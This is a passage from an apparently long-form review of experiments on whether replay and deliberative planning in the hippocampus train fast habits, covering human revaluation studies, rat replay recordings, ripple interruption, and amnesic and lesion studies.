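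The relearning phase included three 30-second rests. To detect reactivation during these rests, the researchers used faces for one stage and scenes for the other, and trained a classifier to recognise the brain activity that each kind of picture produces. If the first stage had used faces, they counted face-like activity during a rest as reactivation of that stage. They ignored the first ten seconds of each rest because activity from the preceding pictures might linger.

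In the changed blocks, people with more reactivation of the first stage later changed their choice more. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 means that two measures put people in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. In the control blocks it was −0.13. The two correlations differed significantly, but the one in the changed blocks was significant only when rewards varied from one visit to the next. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that people may have solved the blocks with fixed rewards too easily for a rest to matter.

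Reactivation in the changed blocks was strongest during the first rest, soon after people had discovered the new rewards. People with stronger brain responses to surprising rewards, in regions including the putamen and anterior cingulate cortex, also showed more reactivation and revaluation. Momennejad and colleagues propose that surprise marks experiences for later replay.

The reviewers, whose comments the journal eLife published with the paper, suggested a different trigger, a surprise that occurs during the rest itself. People might start by updating values at random points in their model of the building. At the first stage they would find a mismatch between the old value of their choice and the new rewards beyond it, and they would keep updating until the mismatch disappeared.

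The reviewers also described a test in which the left-hand choice in a room pays $1 and the right-hand choice $8, and the experimenter then swaps the two. People will be surprised, but the best choice is still worth $8, so the value of going to the room hasn't changed. If surprise during relearning triggers revaluation, people should rehearse the route to that room, whereas on the reviewers' account they should have little to update. Momennejad and colleagues accepted that their data couldn't separate the two accounts, but argued that starting from random points would be too slow in a large environment. Both accounts involve updating during rest, so both are compatible with an offline teacher.

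A more damaging possibility is that people who care more about the task both think about it during the rest and perform better at the end. The researchers replied that this should produce a correlation in the control blocks as well, and that reactivation of the second stage didn't significantly predict revaluation. These controls make a general effect of effort less likely. But the sample was small, the researchers had not preregistered their analyses, and the classifier detected only the category of a picture, so it couldn't tell one face from another or show in what order people reactivated the stages.

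### Crediting the choice that should have led to the reward

A model could also change stored values immediately after a reward. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) looked for such updates in people's opinions of a feature irrelevant to reward.

On each trial, people chose between two coloured shapes. Each colour usually led to its own pair of grey shapes, but on 30% of trials it led to the other pair. People then chose a grey shape and might win a reward. They knew that only the colour of their first choice, not its shape, affected which pair came next. At the end of each trial, they rated how likely one of these first-stage shapes was to be rewarding.

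Suppose a person chooses a red chevron, arrives at the pair that usually follows blue, and wins. A learner without a model credits red and the chevron. A learner with a model can work out that blue was the better way to reach that pair, so the chevron should gain less than it would after a win by red's usual route. The ratings of 26 people showed both influences. On an index of differences in percentile points, reward by itself raised ratings by 8.8 points, and the model's influence was 5.5 points.

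In a second group, 21 people did not know whether colour or shape determined what came next. Their choices showed no use of a correct model, and the model's influence on their ratings disappeared too. We would expect this if deliberate search had nothing accurate to teach.

Doody and colleagues found no sign that the updates required attention or depended on working memory, which seems to conflict with the effect of tone counting. But their attention test only asked people to recall which side of the screen their chosen shape had been on. This may have been too easy, or may even have drawn attention away from the shape. The updates also seemed to happen when the reward arrived, and updating then may take less effort than linking experiences from separate phases.

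### Differences between people

Replay during a task and replay during rest may suit different ways of choosing. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* (Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in 40 participants, who moved around a map of eight images worth different numbers of points. Antonov and colleagues later used this experiment to model forgetting.

Some trials allowed one move and others allowed two. From most positions, the best first move depended on the number allowed, because a poor image could lead to a very good one. The researchers measured each person's flexibility as the share of their moves that suited the number allowed, minus the share that would have suited the other number. More flexible people also coped better when the images changed in value or swapped places, and they drew more accurate maps afterwards. In a model of people's choices, the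 balance between model-based and model-free choice explained most of the differences in flexibility.

Flexible people replayed more during the task, after seeing where a move had taken them. Less flexible people replayed more during the rests between parts of the task, when they replayed routes they had previously preferred. Eldar and colleagues suggest that replay during rest can prepare a fixed policy in advance, which saves time later but adapts poorly to change.

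This can be reconciled with the finding that reactivation during rest went with more revaluation if rehearsal stores whatever answer the current information supports. Momennejad and colleagues' participants had already encountered the new rewards when they rested, so rehearsal could update an old choice. Rehearsing a favourite route before a change would instead strengthen a choice that was about to become wrong. Another possibility is that the less flexible people replayed their favourite routes because they already had strong habits, and that the replay did nothing to create those habits.

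### A stored value, a remembered plan or fresh planning

A person in Gershman and colleagues' experiment might choose B after resting for at least three reasons. Her stored value for B may have risen during the rest. She may have worked out during the rest that B leads to the blue screen, which pays well, decided to choose B, and now remember that decision. Or she may work this out only when the black screen returns. If she remembers a decision, deliberation has still supplied a later fast answer, much as in alphabet arithmetic, but planning at the moment of choice would involve no teaching.

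Distraction at the time of choice can reveal fresh planning only if it is strong enough to disrupt that planning. Here, planning requires little more than remembering that B leads to the blue screen and that the blue screen gives a high reward. Gershman and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that a similar distraction reduces model-based choice. The test would be more convincing if the same session included a choice that people could make only by planning on the spot, and the tones were shown to disrupt it.

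This kind of distraction can't distinguish a stored value from a remembered decision, since a person can retrieve either one quickly. Changing the situation just before the test might distinguish them. A person who remembers that she chose B for the blue screen can abandon B as soon as she hears that the blue screen no longer counts, while a stored value would stay high until further learning lowered it. The students who kept choosing B after the clearer instructions behaved as if they were using stored values, though they may instead have misunderstood the instructions or forgotten their reasons for choosing B.

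The averages also do not show how individual students changed. The 67 undistracted students in the first experiment chose B 56% of the time in the last phase, with a standard error of 5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 41 points between students. If every student had chosen B with a probability of 56% on each of ten choices, the standard deviation would have been only about 16 points. Many students must therefore have chosen B almost always or almost never. A sudden realisation that B leads to the blue screen would produce this split, but so would a gradual rise in B's stored value among people who always take the higher-valued option.

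The three-minute rest needs a control because it gave students time both to rehearse and to recover from counting tones, and recovering might have helped them plan afterwards. A comparison group could spend the same three minutes on another demanding task. If resting helped more than doing the task, even when students counted tones during the final choices, recovery would be a much less likely explanation.

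Momennejad and colleagues measured reactivation before the final choices, so it can't be a by-product of planning at the test. But reactivating the first stage might have refreshed people's memory of where each choice leads. That would improve their model and make later planning easier without changing any stored value. Wimmer and colleagues found that people replay possible paths just before choosing, so reactivation during rest doesn't rule out further planning at the test.

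Doody and colleagues' ratings are the hardest of these results to explain as planning. People had little reason to make plans about shapes they knew were irrelevant. On average, more than five trials separated the choice of a shape from its rating, and additional analyses showed no sign that people worked out the rating from what they had learned in between. Yet the same people showed no tendency to choose a shape again after it had led to a reward, so the ratings didn't carry over into behaviour.

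## Recordings of hippocampal replay and attempts to interrupt it

People in the revaluation experiments changed their choices after a rest, but their choices alone couldn't show what had happened during the rest. Neuroscientists can record brain activity during such rests and work out which places or pictures it represents. In animals, they can also interrupt the activity and see what the animal then fails to learn.

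### Decoding a replayed path

As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another, each most active in its own area, called its place field. Researchers first found these sequences recurring during sleep and later during waking pauses, as *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* describes. Each recurrence, called a replay, lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, whereas the run took seconds. Replays tend to coincide with sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts in which the hippocampus's electrical signal oscillates 150 to 250 times a second.

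To find out which path a replay follows, researchers first measure how fast each cell fires at each position while the rat runs. They then take the spikes from a short window of rest and calculate how probable each position is:

P(x | spikes) ∝ exp(−τ Σ fᵢ(x)) · Π fᵢ(x)^nᵢ

Here x is a position, fᵢ(x) the firing rate of cell i at that position, nᵢ the number of spikes the cell fired in the window, and τ the window's length. The formula treats the cells as independent and all positions as equally likely beforehand.

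Suppose three cells have their place fields at the start, middle and end of a track, and each fires 20 times a second in its own field and twice a second elsewhere. If the middle cell fires once in a window and the others are silent, the probability is 83% for the middle and 8% for each end. If the three cells fire in order, one in each of three consecutive 20-millisecond windows, the decoded path covers the whole track in 60 milliseconds.

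Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, used a more elaborate decoder with 2-millisecond windows. The decoder's median error was less than 5 centimetres while the rats were moving. In roughly 35 to 47% of ripples, depending on the rat, the decoded position was in a different part of the maze from the rat.

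A decoder shows which place the activity represents but not what the brain uses that activity for. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, notes that replay might be only a by-product of how the cells were already connected.

Researchers look for replay in healthy people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Wimmer and colleagues trained a classifier on people's MEG responses to 12 pictures, recorded before the task began. They then applied it to pauses in the task and tested whether signs of one picture tended to follow signs of another after a fixed lag. Pictures that reappeared in the order of a learned path counted as forward replay, and pictures in the reverse order as backward replay. To estimate how strong a sequence could arise by chance, the researchers shuffled which pictures belonged to which path.

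MEG is poor at locating activity deep in the brain, and *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience* concludes that its classifiers most likely detected patterns in the neocortex. The sequences coincided with a burst of activity at around 140 cycles a second, apparently from the region that contains the hippocampus. Human and rat "replay" are therefore related but different measurements.

### Backward replay of routes not taken

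Liu, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *Experience replay is associated with efficient non-local learning*, tested whether replay could help people use a reward to learn about choices that hadn't led to it. People learned six sequences of pictures, each starting with one of three pictures and ending with one of two. They then learned that, of two sequences with the same start, only one led to a reward. Among the other four sequences, they preferred those that ended with the rewarded picture, although those sequences had not recently led them to a reward. A learner that updates only the sequence it has just followed would not form this preference.

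After the reward, the recordings showed backward replay of the other routes, with about 160 milliseconds between one replayed picture and the next. People with this replay also learned the values of their actions more efficiently. Both the replay and the learning were more pronounced for routes where learning would benefit later choices more. This agrees with the gain-times-need theory, which Mattar and Daw (2018) put forward in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*. (Mattar and Daw are also among the experiment's authors.)

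Backward replay is the efficient way to pass a reward back to earlier choices, as it was for the simulated agent with three states in a row. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations* summarises earlier recordings in which reverse replay in rats tended to start at rewarded places and occurred more often when the reward was larger.

This experiment comes closer than any other human recording to showing a Dyna-like teacher, but its evidence is correlational. The preprint's title, *Experience replay supports non-local learning* (2020), made a stronger claim than the published paper's.

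*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* offers another explanation. Its model associates pictures with the contexts in which they appeared and encodes rewarded items more strongly. In a simulation of Liu and colleagues' task, the model's memories favoured the routes to the rewarded picture after a rest but not before it. Stronger memories of where the routes lead might therefore produce the preference without replay changing a stored value for each choice.

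Wimmer and colleagues found that people could make a similar inference at a different time. Their 24 participants moved between two "worlds" that alternated unpredictably. Each world had two interchangeable pairs of start shapes that led to the same two paths. When participants earned a reward from one pair and then met the other, they had to work out which of the new shapes led to the rewarded path. Forward replay, with a lag of 70 milliseconds between pictures, was stronger before these choices than when the same pair came back.

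After feedback, the replay that favoured less-visited paths ran backward, with a lag of 40 milliseconds. When replay of the other world's paths was strong, people's next choices in that world followed the estimated values more consistently. Wimmer and colleagues also looked for the 160-millisecond replay, but it wasn't related to anything they measured. They suggest that preparing the next choice straight after a reward was less useful because the worlds alternated.

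In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the replay could have changed stored values before the next choice, as the teacher hypothesis requires. The forward replay that Wimmer and colleagues found could just be search at the moment of choice. Their backward replay fits a teacher that relies on memory better than one that searches, because it seems to preserve known paths rather than compare them.

### Replay that doesn't match the next choice

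If replay helps a rat plan, its content should be related to what the rat does next. In 2019, Alyssa Carey and colleagues found an unexpected relation in rats that chose between food in one arm of a T-shaped maze and water in the other. The experimenters made the rats hungry on some days and thirsty on others. Hungry rats went mostly to the food and thirsty rats mostly to the water, but their replay favoured the other arm. This bias was present before the rats had run the maze that day. According to Gillespie and colleagues, there was also no relation between replay and choice from one trial to the next in this experiment.

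The gain-times-need theory can explain part of this result. Suppose a rat was thirsty yesterday and stored a value of 4 for turning towards the water and 3 for turning towards the food. Today it is hungry, and water is worth only 1. Replaying the water arm with today's value lowers the stored 4 to 1, so the rat will turn towards the food instead, a gain of 3 − 1 = 2. Replaying the food arm has no gain, because it wouldn't change the rat's choice. The need is the same for both arms, because the rat chooses between them at the same junction. The theory therefore predicts more replay of the water arm at first.

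Once the rat reliably chooses food, that gain should disappear, but the bias in the recordings didn't reverse with experience. Forgetting might explain why, because in the simulations by Antonov and colleagues, the stored values of neglected options drift upwards, so the agent has to keep correcting them.

Gillespie and colleagues designed a task that gave rats more opportunity to plan. Only one arm of an eight-arm maze gave a large reward at a time. After a rat had earned 4 to 15 rewards there, the large reward moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to wait at a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to replay the options. The four rats had already learned the task well when the recordings began.

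While the rats searched for a new goal, roughly 20% of the replays that represented arms were of the previous goal, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. The arm that a rat was about to choose was slightly over-represented in some rats but not in others, and many trials contained no replay of it. The rats replayed arms they hadn't visited in the last five trials more than arms they had visited in the last one or two.

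The rats' mistakes gave a more direct test. If a rat chose wrongly because it had failed to replay the correct arm, replay of that arm should have been rarer before mistakes. Three rats showed no consistent difference, and the fourth replayed the correct arm more before its mistakes. A statistical model that used the number of replays of each kind could distinguish correct trials from errors hardly better than chance. Replaying the previous goal didn't make a rat any more or less likely to return to it. The rats stopped favouring an old goal within a few trials, but they kept replaying it through at least two later changes of goal.

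The basic gain-times-need theory doesn't readily predict such persistent replay. Replay that lowers the old goal's value brings a gain only until the rat stops going there, and after that the need for that choice is also low. Sagiv and colleagues' version for unknown future goals explains the replay better because it predicts continued rehearsal of routes to former goals.

Other recordings support the view that replay serves planning. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported in 2013 that rats tended to replay the path they were about to take to a remembered goal. *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences* (2015) found the same tendency and also examined trials in which the animals made errors.

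Gillespie and colleagues suspect that the goals in such tasks are prominent in replay because they have been rewarded so often. In their rats, replay of the current goal increased consistently only after about five rewards. However, *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022), which used the same task as Pfeiffer and Foster, reports that replay of a new goal can increase quickly with learning.

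In a maze where some arms delivered shocks, replay favoured neither the safe arms nor the dangerous ones. Nearly all of it occurred at the reward site between trials, and *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) concludes that this replay was unlikely to be route planning.

A mismatch between replay and the next choice is evidence against search at the moment of decision, but not necessarily against teaching, since replay may train the rat offline for choices it won't make until much later. But Gillespie and colleagues also found no consistent relation between replay of the previous goal and the number of visits to it over the whole next block of trials. If replay was training a preference, the effect didn't show in the rats' behaviour during that block. They propose that replay maintains memories of important places and of places the animal hasn't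 visited lately.

### What happens when researchers interfere

Recordings can't show whether an animal would have learned less without its replays. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues trained rats in an eight-arm maze where the same three arms always held food. While the rats rested and slept after each day's training, a computer detected ripples as they began and triggered a small electrical pulse that cut them short. Control rats received similar pulses shortly after their ripples. The rats whose ripples were cut short were slower to learn which arms held food.

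This shows that something about ripples, or the hippocampal activity that accompanies them, matters for learning. The control group makes it unlikely that the pulses themselves impaired learning. However, the pulses interrupted ripples regardless of which path, if any, the ripples contained. The interruptions might have disrupted training of the neocortex or striatum, or a process that strengthens memories within the hippocampus.

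In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples in awake rats that were learning a W-shaped track. The rats had to alternate between the outer arms, returning to the centre after each visit. From the centre, a rat had to remember which outer arm it had visited last, while from an outer arm it only had to return to the centre. Interrupting ripples impaired the choice from the centre but not the return. The rats could therefore still learn a simple rule from reward, but had trouble using a recent memory to make the next choice. This could mean that they had lost a process that helps them plan or one that helps them learn the alternation.

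In 2015, Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues recorded a single place cell in each sleeping mouse and, rather than suppressing ripples, stimulated a bundle of reward-signalling fibres whenever the cell fired. When the mice woke up, they went straight to that cell's place field and spent more time there than before, although they had received no reward there while awake.

This experiment is the clearest demonstration that activity during sleep can change a later preference. But the researchers supplied the reward signal, so it shows what the brain can learn from place-cell firing rather than what it normally learns on its own. The experiment also involved no search, because nothing compared that place with another. Since the mice headed directly for the place on waking, they may have learned that it was good and then planned a route there, rather than acquiring a fixed habit.

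Increasing natural replay has proved harder than interrupting it. In *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, trained rats produced more replay of distant places in the period before a reward, but over the periods before and after the reward combined, they replayed such places no more than a control group did. The training seems to have changed the timing of replay more than the amount. The content also stayed much the same, with previous goals still over-represented.

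### Reaching the striatum and the cortex

For replay to train a fast policy outside the hippocampus, the activity has to reach the regions that store the policy and change connections there. In 2009, Carien Lansink and colleagues looked for the first step. They recorded from the hippocampus and the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, which receives signals from the hippocampus and responds to reward, as rats ran around a track with reward sites and then slept. Pairs of cells, one from each region, that had fired together on the track tended to fire together again during sleep. The hippocampal cell usually fired first. The effect was strongest when the striatal cell had responded to reward.

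We would expect this order if the hippocampus supplied the place and the striatum connected it to a reward. But the dorsolateral striatum, not the ventral striatum, is the part most closely tied to habits. The recordings also measured when the cells fired and not whether their connections changed strength, so they show that the striatum could have learned from the replay but not that it did.

Dopamine could provide the missing signal, since it adjusts connections from cortex to striatum. Stephen Gomperts and colleagues (2015) recorded from the hippocampus and the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies dopamine to the ventral striatum. Reward-responsive cells in the ventral tegmental area fired in coordination with hippocampal replay when rats were awake and resting, and this coordination was weaker in deep sleep. Waking replay may therefore be more effective than sleep replay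 at changing values through dopamine. However, the cells' firing during replay doesn't establish whether they conveyed the correct prediction error for the replayed path.

In people, the order of events varies. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in judging value, became active about 10 milliseconds before backward replay of rewarded sequences, so the reward system might help select what the brain replays. *Non-feature-specific elevated responses and feature-specific backward replay in human brain* (2025) found activity in the medial temporal lobe shortly before activity at ripple frequency increased in the visual cortex. Participants had only watched a sequence of visual stimuli, so sequences can reach the cortex, or at least arise there, even when there is no decision for replay to improve.

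*Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity in dCA1 and medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2026) reports recordings from five rats as they learned where two rewards were hidden. The locations changed every day. During this learning, activity in the hippocampus was coordinated with activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in evaluating outcomes. The rats made most of their improvement in about the first ten of 40 daily trials. Learning goals this quickly is useful to an animal that plans, and it doesn't require a slowly trained habit.

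A stronger test would block signals from the hippocampus to one part of the striatum only during replay, leaving the hippocampus itself unaffected. The animal would then have to make a choice that the replay should have improved, under conditions that prevent it from planning. A deficit would be much harder to explain as damage to the animal's memory or its ability to search.

### Replay that changes activity and not connections

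Jensen and colleagues propose that replay can help an animal choose without teaching it anything lasting. In their network, which can pause to imagine a sequence of moves, the prefrontal cortex has a pattern of activity, h, that changes according to

h(k) = φ(x(k), h(k − 1); θ)

where k counts the steps of computation, x is the input and θ stands for the connection weights. An imagined sequence, called a rollout, returns to the network as part of x. It therefore changes h, and with it the probability of each move, while θ stays the same.

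The network had 20 seconds in each maze to find a hidden goal and then keep returning to it from random positions. A physical move took 0.4 seconds and a rollout of up to eight imagined moves took 0.12 seconds, so each rollout left less time for moving. The network became more likely to take a rollout's first move if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it missed. The more rollouts the network ran before setting off, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to get back to the goal. Most of this improvement disappeared when the researchers withheld the rollouts' results from the network. The researchers reset the network's hidden state h at the start of each new maze, which erased everything the rollouts had contributed.

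They then reanalysed recordings from rats that had to keep returning to a home location in a maze with movable walls. The rats' replays mostly respected the current walls and passed through the home location more often than chance. If a replay reached home, the rat was more likely to set off in the replayed direction. When a rat replayed several paths in a row without moving, the later ones reached home more often, as if each replay had improved the policy that produced the next. Neither pattern appeared on trials when the rat didn't know where the reward was.

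Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that these data don't establish cause. A rat that already knows the way might both replay it correctly and take it. The rise over successive replays could also occur if rats stop replaying after a success, though an enforced delay before the next reward makes this less likely. The relation between replay and direction contrasts with the results of Gillespie and colleagues, possibly because this maze and its home location changed between sessions, so the rats had to work out new routes, whereas the eight-arm maze always had the same layout.

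The model also makes it harder to infer teaching from a change with practice. The network used many rollouts early in training and later acted more often without them. The teacher hypothesis predicts this shift from slow choices to fast ones, but the rollouts never served as training targets. The network's weights changed through the rewards it earned, and the rollouts contributed by influencing which moves it made.

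Planning in a familiar place may not need replay. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which separate groups of cells represent where the animal will be after one step, two steps and so on. Connections between the groups match the layout of the environment. Given the current position and the goal as inputs, the activity settles into a complete path without trying out one sequence after another. If the goal changes, only the inputs need to change. The theory is based on simulations and on recordings of sequence memory, so it still needs a direct test during planning.

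Jensen and colleagues note that the earlier network is compatible with slower learning from replay. The interruption experiments suggest that both processes may occur. In Jadhav and colleagues' task, the rats chose within seconds of a waking ripple, soon enough for changed prefrontal activity to guide them. Girardeau and colleagues' rats returned to the maze the day after their interrupted sleep. A pattern of activity is unlikely to have lasted that long, so the ripples had probably helped to change some neural connections, although these may have been in the hippocampus.

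## Habits learned without a deliberative teacher: amnesic patients and lesioned animals

If a fast policy needs a slow teacher, damage to the teacher should stop new habits from forming. Researchers can test this in patients with amnesia and in animals with lesions (experimental damage to a chosen brain region). If a habit forms anyway, the damaged region was not necessary for it, though it might have sped up learning if intact. The damage has to come before training, because otherwise the teacher may already have taught the habit. It also has to remove the whole teacher, and search uses the prefrontal cortex and part of the striatum as well as the hippocampus.

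### Learning object pairs without remembering them

In *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness*, Bayley, Frascino and Squire (2005) trained two patients, EP and GP. Both had large lesions of the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and neither could form new conscious memories. They saw eight pairs of everyday objects, five times each per session, and the same object in each pair was always the correct choice.

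Healthy people learned the pairs within a few sessions. EP had 36 sessions and GP had 28, over several months, and both slowly improved from guessing to more than 80% correct. Even then, neither could describe the task, the instructions or the objects at the start of a session. When the researchers mixed all 16 objects together and asked the patients to sort the correct ones from the rest, the patients' performance collapsed. EP and GP seem to have learned a response to a particular pair in a particular setting, whereas someone who remembers that the sponge is correct and the toy boat is not can use that fact however the objects are presented.

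Neither hippocampal replay nor conscious memories of earlier sessions can have taught the patients these choices. It is less certain that the choices were habits in the strict sense, because nobody tested whether the patients would keep choosing an object after its reward had lost its appeal.

An earlier experiment had a different result. In *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task*, Hood, Postle and Corkin (1999) tested HM, a patient whose surgery had removed much of the hippocampus on both sides, on ten pairs of objects. A coin lay hidden under one object in each pair. In the first version, HM only pointed to an object, and he scored 60% on the first day and 50% on the sixth, while healthy people went from 47% to 90% in a single day. His score rose from 42% to 62% when he had to move the object. Hood and colleagues concluded that people can't learn such pairs by habit.

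HM may have had too little practice. He had 360 trials in each of these runs, while EP and GP had more than 1,000. His reasoning may also have interfered. When asked how he chose, he usually said he picked the side opposite his last choice, but this would find the coin only half the time. Monkeys with medial temporal damage do better. In one version of the task, they saw each of 20 pairs only once a day and learned as fast as healthy monkeys.

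### The weather prediction task

In the weather prediction task, a person sees one, two or three of four cards and predicts rain or sunshine. One card goes with rain 75% of the time and another with sunshine 75% of the time, while each of the other two goes with one outcome only 57% of the time. The designers expected this unreliable feedback to make remembering single trials useless, so that people would have to learn gradually.

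In *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* (1994), Knowlton, Squire and Gluck found that amnesic patients and healthy people learned a probabilistic classification task at the same rate, rising from 50% to about 65% correct over 50 trials. In *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans* (1996), Knowlton, Mangels and Squire compared amnesic patients with patients who had Parkinson's disease, which deprives the striatum of dopamine. The amnesic patients learned normally but remembered little about the training, while the Parkinson's patients remembered the training but failed to learn the task. Knowlton and colleagues took this double dissociation as evidence of two separate systems learning in parallel. Patients with Huntington's disease, which also damages the striatum, have trouble with the task too.

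However, a player can do well while knowing very little. In *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022) tested 22 young adults on a version with sea animals as the cues and snow or sun as the outcomes. They scored an answer as correct if it was the likelier outcome for that combination of animals. On their list of trials, a player who answered "snow" whenever the animal that best predicted snow appeared, and "sun" whenever it didn't, would score 89%. A player who learned only what each animal meant by itself, and guessed whenever two or three appeared together, would score about 65%. The patients in 1994 scored about the same as this second player, though their version used slightly different odds. Most of the young adults relied mainly on the two most predictive animals.

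An amnesic patient might find such a rule by reasoning and keep it in mind for the few minutes that 50 trials take. Her inability to answer questions afterwards wouldn't rule this out, since she could forget the rule as soon as her attention moved on. This objection doesn't apply to EP and GP, who had to retain their learning from one day to the next.

Other evidence on the role of conscious reasoning is mixed. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that both Parkinson's patients and healthy older adults did poorly at the weather task, and concluded that the task depends on explicit processes. Li, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, compared people who learned from feedback with people who memorised cards and outcomes shown together. Cutting the time per trial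 from 7 seconds to 3 reduced what both groups could say about the task, but only the memorisers became less accurate. Some learning from feedback therefore doesn't seem to depend on what people can put into words.

The amnesic patients also fell behind after about 50 trials. *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* attributes this to conscious memory starting to help healthy people at about that point. The same gap could appear if the hippocampus speeds up habit learning through replay, and the scores fit both explanations. de Montpellier, Bernhard and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding*, also cite a modified version of the task in which patients with hippocampal damage performed poorly, apparently because they couldn't combine several cards. De Montpellier and colleagues accept that learning from feedback relies more on the striatum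 than memorising does, but warn that neither version isolates one system.

Parkinson's disease does not test the habit system in isolation either. *Advanced Parkinson's disease effect on goal-directed and habitual processes* describes 16 patients who learned which way to move a joystick for each of three patterns. They were slow both before their first correct response, while people are still working out the answer, and afterwards, as the response starts to become habitual. Only the later deficit increased with the severity of the disease.

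Amnesic patients can sometimes also learn from more complicated rewards. *Emotion-based learning* describes a patient, SL, who played the Iowa Gambling Task, where players must learn which decks of cards pay off in the long run. He did about as well as healthy people over three weekly sessions, even though the good decks changed between sessions and he didn't recognise the examiner. Not all amnesic patients can do this.

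### Place and response in rats

In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to find food in one arm of a plus-shaped maze, always starting from the same arm. *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes the probe trial that followed, in which the rats started from the opposite arm. A rat that had learned where the food was would go to the same place, while a rat that had learned which way to turn would make the same turn and end up in the wrong arm. Just before the probe, the experimenters injected some rats with lidocaine, an anaesthetic that briefly silences a small brain region.

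| Region silenced | Probe on day 8 | Probe on day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly went to the place | Mostly repeated the turn |
| Hippocampus | No preference | Mostly repeated the turn |
| Dorsal striatum | Mostly went to the place | Mostly went to the place |

With practice, control of the rats' behavior shifted from the hippocampus to the striatum, but the rats kept their knowledge of the place and used it when the striatum was inactive.

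This experiment doesn't show that the turning habit can form without a teacher, though researchers often cite it as evidence of independent systems. The hippocampus worked normally throughout training, so it could have trained the striatum during those two weeks. By day 16, the habit no longer needed the hippocampus, which we would also expect if the hippocampus had finished training the striatum by then.

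Lesions made before training are more informative. In 1989, Packard and two colleagues cut the fornix of rats, a large bundle of fibres connecting the hippocampus with deeper structures, then trained the rats to enter whichever arms of a maze were lit. These rats learned faster than intact ones. In this task, the hippocampus seems to have competed with the habit rather than taught it.

### Removing goal-directed control

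Damage to the hippocampus removes only part of what an animal needs for deliberation. In *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* (2005), Henry Yin and colleagues disrupted goal-directed choice more directly, by damaging the rear part of the dorsomedial striatum in rats. They then trained the rats to press two levers for two different foods. Afterwards, the researchers made one food unattractive, or broke the link between pressing a lever and getting its food. The damaged rats had learned to press, but unlike intact rats, they didn't adjust their pressing in either test.

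Damage to the dorsolateral striatum disrupts habit formation in rats. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats on interval schedules, in which a lever press earns food only after some time has passed since the last reward. This training usually makes pressing habitual, but rats with the damage still pressed less when the food lost its value.

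Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex before training has much the same effect as damage to the dorsomedial striatum. Ostlund and Balleine (2005), in *Lesions of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Disrupt the Acquisition But Not the Expression*, explain that rats with this early damage learn actions that do not adjust to later changes in the outcome. Rats do not need the region to perform a goal-directed action they have already learned. Naneix, Marchand and colleagues, in *A role for medial prefrontal dopaminergic innervation in instrumental conditioning*, destroyed the dopamine supply to this part of the cortex before training, and their rats learned the response at a normal rate.

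These results are stronger evidence than the amnesia results that habits can be learned without a deliberative teacher. If a rat presses just as hard for food that now disgusts it, it isn't using the food's new value when it chooses, and rehearsal hasn't carried that value into its stored tendencies. Yet the rat learned to press. It could still have used a cruder form of search during training, one that the devaluation test doesn't detect, but the results can be explained without it.

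### How reward can form a habit by itself

A simple learning rule explains how such a habit could form. Suppose a patient sees a sponge beside a toy boat, reaches for the sponge and is right. Cortical neurons that respond to the pair have just helped to activate striatal neurons that promote the reach. The connections between them stay marked for a short time as recently active. If the reward is better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the marked connections, and if it is worse, a dip in dopamine weakens them. In symbols,

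Δw = α · δ · e

where w is the strength of a connection, α the learning rate, δ the reward prediction error and e the mark, which is close to 1 for connections that were just active and 0 for the rest. The rule needs no model, and the brain never has to compare imagined outcomes. The first reach can be a guess.

Suppose that the strength starts at 0, that it also serves as the expected reward, that a correct choice is worth 1 and that α is 0.01. Five correct choices, as many as one session allows for each pair, raise the strength only to 0.05. After 180 correct choices, or 36 sessions, it reaches 0.84. A patient could therefore improve steadily for months while remembering none of the sessions. (Some researchers propose that repetition alone strengthens habits, without the reward term, and they also disagree about whether the striatum or the cortex learns first.)

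Learning of this kind need not be slow. In *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning*, Dienes, Baddeley and Jansari (2012) asked an amnesic patient, JC, to predict whether a square would appear on the left or the right. The sequence was random, so there was nothing to learn, but people's guesses still depended on what they had just seen. JC's guesses depended unusually strongly on the last trial or two, which implies a high learning rate. A high rate would be a handicap in the weather task, because one misleading trial would undo the effect of many good ones. JC is only one patient, but if other amnesic patients learn this way, it may be another reason why they fell behind after 50 trials.

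Direct reinforcement also works less well when the answer depends on a combination of events. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* notes that damage to the medial temporal lobe impairs even unconscious learning of sequences in which each event depends on more than the previous one.

### Deliberation after hippocampal damage

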